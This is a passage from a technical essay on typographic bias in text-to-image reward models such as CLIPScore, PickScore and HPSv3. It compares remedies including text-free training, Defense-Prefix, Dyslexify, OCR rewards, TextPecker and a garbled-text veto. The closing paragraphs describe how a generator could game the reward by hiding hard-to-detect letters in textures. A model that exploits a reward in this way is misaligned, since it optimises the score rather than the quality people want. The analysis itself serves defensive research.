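A trained reward model may behave differently from the VLM it started from. If HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as Su and colleagues report, its base model gained less than one point from the translucent prompt under every scoring method. But preference training lowered that model's average accuracy on their tests of visual understanding from 89.4% to 76.5%, which is still above CLIP's. When the wrong caption added something that wasn't in the image, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 79.9%, below CLIP's.

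A model that checks the scene less reliably might depend more on easy clues such as printed words. It might also give less weight to the prompt, so repeating the prompt in the picture would raise the score little. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example of the second tendency. The prompt asked for a black-and-white film look, but HPSv3 scored a colour image 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. By the logistic formula, that gap predicts that the colour image would be preferred about 84% of the time, before allowing for the spread that HPSv3 assigns to its scores. Neither result measures the effect of visible text.

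Adding a rule about captions to HPSv3's input might have no effect, because its training on people's choices didn't teach it to follow such rules. The audit of FLUX.2-dev also found garbled or unrequested text after training that probably used a reward based on Qwen3.6-27B. That text may come from the generator's own tendencies rather than from the reward.

### How far is the effect peculiar to CLIP?

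Judges that transcribe text well, including one with a SigLIP encoder, also give credit for prompt words printed in an image. CLIP seems to differ in that its training more directly rewards the match between printed and typed words, and its score can't follow a rule about when to ignore printed words. VLM judges vary much more. Printing the whole instruction on a faulty picture raised some scores by nearly a fifth of the scale, while printing a single keyword barely affected GPT-4.1's scores.

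These results still don't show which kind of model is more biased, because a cosine and a grade out of 5 have different units. The 500 images from Hwang and colleagues offer a way to compare them, since each has a human rating. Researchers could fit a line through each model's scores for the unedited images, with slope b for every point of human rating, and then compute

bias in human rating points = (score with words − score without words) / b

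A result of 1 would mean that the words raise the score as much as an improvement that people rate one point higher. The calculation works for CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv3 and a VLM judge, provided that each model's scores rise with the human ratings.

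## How can unrequested text go unrewarded while requested text still counts?

No single remedy that researchers have tested removes the bonus for printing CAT on a picture of a cat while still rewarding a picture of a birthday cake for showing the words the prompt requests. Developers can change CLIP's training data, its encoders or the reward. Changes to the data and the image encoder weaken CLIP's ability to read, which reduces the bonus for unrequested text but also makes requested text harder to check. Changing the reward is the more promising place to start because it can treat requested and unrequested text differently.

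### Training CLIP without printed words

The most thorough remedy is to train CLIP on images that contain no text. To train the text-free model in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin and colleagues removed every LAION-2B image in which their program had detected text. They then kept image-caption pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score above 0.45, and removed duplicates. Because they filtered by CLIP score after removing the images with detected text, text could help a pair pass only if the program had missed it.

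| Model | Training pairs | Reading score | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free CLIP | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| DataComp large, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% | 43.7% |

The text-free model's reading score is about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. It also recognises objects less accurately, but it had only about a quarter as many training pairs, which may explain much of the gap. It recognised objects better than the unfiltered DataComp model, which had twelve times as many pairs as it did, although the text-free model's data were also cleaner.

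Cao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every model the same number of training steps. They either removed the images with text from their 1.1 billion pairs or blurred the text. To test the models, they printed the name of an easily confused class on each ImageNet test picture.

| Training data | Plain ImageNet | With a wrong name printed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
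| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Removing the images worked much better than blurring their text. This may be because blurring keeps captions that repeat the blurred words, and any words the text detector missed still help match those captions. With a larger model, ViT-L/14, removing the images raised accuracy on the pictures with wrong names from 41.5% to 74.6%, but accuracy on plain pictures rose by only 0.3 points.

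T-MARS, the method of Maini and colleagues, is less drastic than removing every image with text. It masks the text in each image before computing the CLIP score for filtering, so it tends to drop pairs that match only through their printed words. A book cover can stay if its picture also fits the caption. The remaining images keep their text during training, so this method should preserve more of the model's ability to read, and probably more of its bonus for visible text too.

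Lin and colleagues found that BLIP models trained on text-free images were worse at finding the right photograph for a caption that mentions text. On TextCaps, a test set of such captions, BLIP ranked the right photograph first for 31.8% of captions after text-free training, compared with 56.3% after training on random pairs and 70.1% when every training image contained text. On ordinary COCO photographs, the figures were 50.0%, 48.9% and 42.9%. Matching a TextCaps caption to a photograph is close to what a reward model does when a prompt requests text, so a text-free base model would probably be a poor judge of such prompts.

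Cao and colleagues accept that their model may lose the ability to read, and recommend a separate OCR model for text. A developer who followed this advice would also need a text-free replacement for ViT-H/14, and would then have to repeat the preference training, which took less than an hour for PickScore.

### A learned word before the noun

Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP unchanged and edits its text input. Azuma and Matsui learned a vector for an invented word placed before an object's name, as in "a photo of a (invented word) dog". With this prefix, "dog" should still match pictures of dogs but no longer match the printed word DOG.

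To learn the vector, they took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class on a copy of each. Training minimises a sum of two losses:

L = L_defence + 3 × L_identity

L_defence is the ordinary classification loss on the copies, computed with the invented word in front of every class name. It falls when CLIP picks the true class despite the printed name. L_identity measures how much adding the invented word changes CLIP's probabilities for the unaltered photographs. Minimizing it keeps words like "dog" from losing their usual meaning. Both encoders stay frozen, so training adjusts only the invented word's vector.

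Azuma and Matsui compared the result with two methods that do alter CLIP's output or weights. One is a projection that Materzyńska and colleagues trained to separate written words from objects. The other, PAINT, fine-tunes the image encoder on pictures with wrong names printed on them, then averages the new weights with the original ones. The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of ordinary images, on the same images with wrong names printed on them, and on three sets of photographs with real misleading labels.

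| Method | Ordinary images | Printed wrong names | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Defense-Prefix lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary images. On images with printed names, it restored on average only about a third of the accuracy lost to the printed text.

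The method would suit a reward model in one respect, because a developer could put the invented word before nouns that name things and leave it out before words that should appear as text in the image. In "a cat holding a sign that reads CAT", the prefix would go before only the first "cat". However, Azuma and Matsui evaluated the prefix on classification and object detection, with short phrases that name one object, and didn't test it on a preference model. It may work differently in a long prompt with a dozen nouns. Their CLIP-guided pictures suggest that the prefix may also turn readable prompt words into nonsense strings.

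### Switching off the heads that carry text

Dyslexify changes the image encoder without any training, by switching off the attention heads that carry text. Hufe and colleagues start with the heads that give lettering the most attention, and stop when switching off the next one would lower accuracy on plain pictures by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. For ViT-H, this took 6.7 hours on one GPU, compared with 11 hours to learn a Defense-Prefix. ViT-H's accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading handwritten notes rose by 15 to 27 points. Neither method is clearly better at resisting such notes. On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better on two of the three sets (71.0% against 62.2%, and 76.4% against 71.8%), but Defense-Prefix did far better on the third (82.8% against 60.6%).

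Dyslexify also worked on a CLIP model that other researchers had fine-tuned to diagnose skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading labels lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads brought it back to 81.4%. This makes it more plausible that the method would work on PickScore or HPSv2, which are also fine-tuned CLIP models, but Hufe and colleagues didn't test a reward model. The method would also make a reward model worse at recognising requested text. Across their five models and two lists of candidate words, accuracy at recognising cropped words fell by about 8 to 30 points, and they advise against using the edited models where reading is useful.

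Hufe and colleagues got better results with a simpler method than Dyslexify. They used OCR to find the text in each picture and blurred it before passing the picture to the unedited CLIP model. ViT-H then recognised 80.0% of the objects in pictures with a wrong name printed on them, compared with 75.3% with Dyslexify, and its accuracy on plain pictures hardly changed. Unlike Dyslexify, blurring requires running a text detector on every image, but it lets a developer choose which text to blur. A program could transcribe the text, compare it with the words the prompt requests, and blur only the rest.

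Blurring or ignoring text can also hide bad lettering. If garbled signs no longer affect the score, a generator can fill a street scene with them without penalty. Removing the bonus for unrequested text is therefore not enough if people also dislike how that text looks.

### Separate rewards for requested text

An OCR reward checks requested text directly. A program transcribes the words in the image and compares them with the words in the prompt. Ban and colleagues added such a reward when they trained Ideogram 4. They extracted each string that a prompt asked to see in the image, and a VLM transcribed the image without access to the prompt. Each string then received

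0.5 × exact + 0.3 × partial + 0.2 × recall

"Exact" is 1 if the whole requested string appears in the transcription and 0 otherwise. "Partial" measures how similar the string is to the transcription, and "recall" is the share of the string's words that appear anywhere in the transcription. The image's reward is the average over all requested strings.

Suppose the prompt requests HAPPY BIRTHDAY and the cake says HAPPY BIRTDAY. The exact score is 0, and one of the two words is right, so recall is 0.5. If the similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character errors divided by the string's length of 14, including the space, the partial score is about 0.93. The total is

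0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.38

The correct string would receive a reward of 1, so the missing letter cuts the reward by more than half. CLIPScore, by contrast, barely changes when a method corrects misspelt words.

This formula protects requested text but does little to discourage unrequested text. A cake that said HAPPY BIRTHDAY and also had CAKE written on it would still get full marks for "exact" and "recall". Ban and colleagues leave the OCR reward out for prompts that request no text, so writing CAT in the image could still raise the preference score for the prompt "a cat". They also don't report a matching Ideogram run without the OCR reward, so it is unclear how much of the generator's lost writing ability the reward restored.

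Training on an OCR reward alone can make the rest of the picture worse. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 3 with a version trained on an OCR reward. The training raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but human evaluators rated the trained version's images lower for aesthetics and quality. The researchers say such rewards put too much emphasis on text. A generator can presumably score higher by making the words large and plain, even if the composition suffers.

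To limit this damage, Mao and colleagues used a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference images for each prompt, and added a reward for similarity to them. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the new images to those from the version trained on OCR alone in 85.3% of comparisons. The new images were still slightly less attractive than the original generator's.

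### Malformed letters that OCR corrects

OCR programs are built to recover the intended word, so they can overlook malformed letters. If a sign shows COFFEE with a broken F, the program may still transcribe it as COFFEE. It may also skip a smudged line. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine OCR programs and VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could count malformed characters in generated images. On whole images with English text, none had an F1 score above 0.22. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector would score 1.

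The researchers fine-tuned two VLMs, each with about eight billion parameters, on 1.4 million samples. The samples included generated images in which annotators had marked malformed characters, and artificial Chinese characters with strokes deleted, swapped or added. The models transcribe text and put a marker wherever a character is malformed. They scored 0.86 and 0.87 on the English test.

The *TextPecker* reward is the average of a letter score and a word score:

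letter score = 1 − 5 × (malformed characters / all characters), but at least 0

word score = 1 − (spelling errors + unmatched words) / (number of words requested or shown, whichever is larger)

To compute the word score, a program pairs each requested word with the most similar word in the image. Each pair gets a spelling error from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Words left without a partner count as full errors, whether they are missing from the image or weren't in the request, so an extra word lowers the reward even when it is spelled perfectly. If the cake says HAPPY BIRTHDAY CAKE, for example, all the letters may be well formed, but the word score is only 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 and the reward is about 0.83.

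One malformed letter in HAPPY BIRTHDAY would lower the reward by a similar amount. With 13 letters, the letter score would be 1 − 5/13 ≈ 0.62. If the letter is in BIRTHDAY, its marker also counts as a spelling error, which lowers the word score to about 0.94 and the reward to 0.78. An ordinary OCR reward would be 1 if the program read the letter as intended.

Zhu and colleagues then trained FLUX.1-dev on different versions of the reward and scored the English text in its images. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the letter score here doesn't multiply errors by five.

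| Reward | Letter score | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| Ordinary OCR, whole string | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| Ordinary OCR, word by word | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| *TextPecker* reader, word by word | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| The same with the letter score added | 0.988 | 0.719 |

Ordinary OCR had already produced nearly all of the improvement in letter shapes, despite its leniency. It probably still rewards clearer letters because badly deformed ones are harder to transcribe. *TextPecker* helped more with the words. However, the same model supplied the reward and graded the results, which favours generators trained on it. On OneIG-Bench, which has its own OCR-based text score, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.567 to 0.754 with ordinary OCR and to 0.845 with *TextPecker*. On another benchmark, CVTG-2K, the two rewards were level at about 0.78.

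Because it penalizes extra words, this reward suits the problem better than an OCR reward that checks only for the requested strings. But Zhu and colleagues designed it for prompts that request text. If a prompt requests none, the formula gives a word score of 0 to any image that contains a word, even if the word belongs there, as on a bakery's sign. A developer would need to exempt prompts for scenes where text naturally appears.

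Artistic lettering is also difficult to judge, because a deliberate flourish can resemble a mistake. In the supplement to *TextPecker*, the F1 score for detecting malformed characters fell from 0.752 on normal images to 0.571 on extremely stylised lettering. The supplement also reports that training only on text rewards reduced aesthetic and image quality. The researchers therefore added an aesthetics predictor and PickScore, which made up a tenth of the total weight. Because PickScore is based on CLIP, adding it may bring back a small bonus for printing words from the prompt.

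### A veto on garbled text

Ban and colleagues tried to stop the preference reward from encouraging garbled text, one of two faults they had found in their audit of FLUX.2-dev. A VLM judge checks each image for garbled, misspelt or meaningless text and for text repeated many times. If it finds any, the image can't earn a positive preference reward:

new preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a positive z means the image scored above average. The value of v is 1 if the check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The rewards for following the prompt stay the same.

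The alternative is to treat a clean result as another reward and add it to the total. Suppose three quarters of the images in a batch pass the check. After the same normalisation, a pass scores +0.58 and a failure −1.73. The table compares the two methods for four invented images.

| Image | Preference reward | With the veto | With the check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, no text | +0.60 | +0.60 | +1.18 |
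| Very attractive, garbled sign | +1.20 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Dull, no text | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.08 |
| Dull, garbled sign | −0.50 | −0.50 | −2.23 |

Without either method, the very attractive picture with the garbled sign would rank first. Both methods rank the clean, attractive picture above it. But adding the check also raises the dull, text-free picture above average, so a generator could earn reward by avoiding text. The veto gives no reward for passing the check, but it doesn't penalise garbled text in images that already score below average.

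In training, the veto worked much better than adding the signal. With the Arena preference reward, the trained generator beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 63.5% of comparisons with the veto and 52.6% with the added signal, according to the Gemini judge. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. The veto also covered a drift towards photorealism, so these results don't isolate the effect on text.

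The veto didn't improve the overall win rate either. The corresponding runs without any check won slightly more comparisons (64.2% and 58.1%), although the confidence intervals overlap. The veto may have helped with text, since clean text rendering accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it when the Arena reward was used. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto raised the win rate to 66.0% for the Arena pair and 62.6% for the PickScore pair, so the two models in each pair seem to have had different strengths.

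Ban and colleagues also use a language model to decide which checks apply to each prompt. For example, the photorealism check makes no sense when the prompt asks for a photograph. Selecting checks this way raised the win rate from 55.9% to 63.5% with the Arena reward, but made almost no difference with PickScore (57.0% and 57.1%). The text check ran on every image, so the improvement probably had little to do with text.

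A correctly spelled CAT on a picture of a cat would pass the text check, which covers only garbled or repeated text. The separate reward that discourages additions might penalize it, since the checklist for strict prompts covers prominent details that the prompt didn't request. But fewer than a third of the training prompts were strict. For the others, an unrequested word that passed the text check could keep its whole bonus unless it broke an explicit instruction.

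### Combining a blurred score with an OCR reward

Blurring and OCR rewards could cover each other's weaknesses. A developer could score each image twice with the preference model, once as it is and once with the unrequested text blurred, and keep the lower score:

reward = min(score of the image, score with unrequested text blurred) + reward for requested text

Suppose the labelled cat has a PickScore of 29, which falls to 27 when the word CAT is blurred. The reward uses 27, the same as for the plain cat, so the word adds nothing. If a garbled sign lowers another picture's score from 27 to 26, the reward uses 26 and the penalty remains. A BAKERY sign over a bakery door would not raise the reward, but it would hardly lower it unless the blur itself reduced the score. Painting over random patches the size of the shared words lowered the scores of LAION images by only about 0.17 points on this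 scale. For requested text, the developer could use the formula from Ban and colleagues or the *TextPecker* reward, applied only to the strings in the prompt.

The studies of these components don't test them together, and the combination would depend heavily on the text detector. CLIP can respond to partial or misspelt words that an OCR program might miss. A generator trained on the combined reward could learn to put rough letters in fur, foliage or brickwork, where they would raise the score without being detected and blurred. Developers would need to check for such lettering during training, and people would be better at this than the detector, because the generator would have learned to produce letters that the detector misses.
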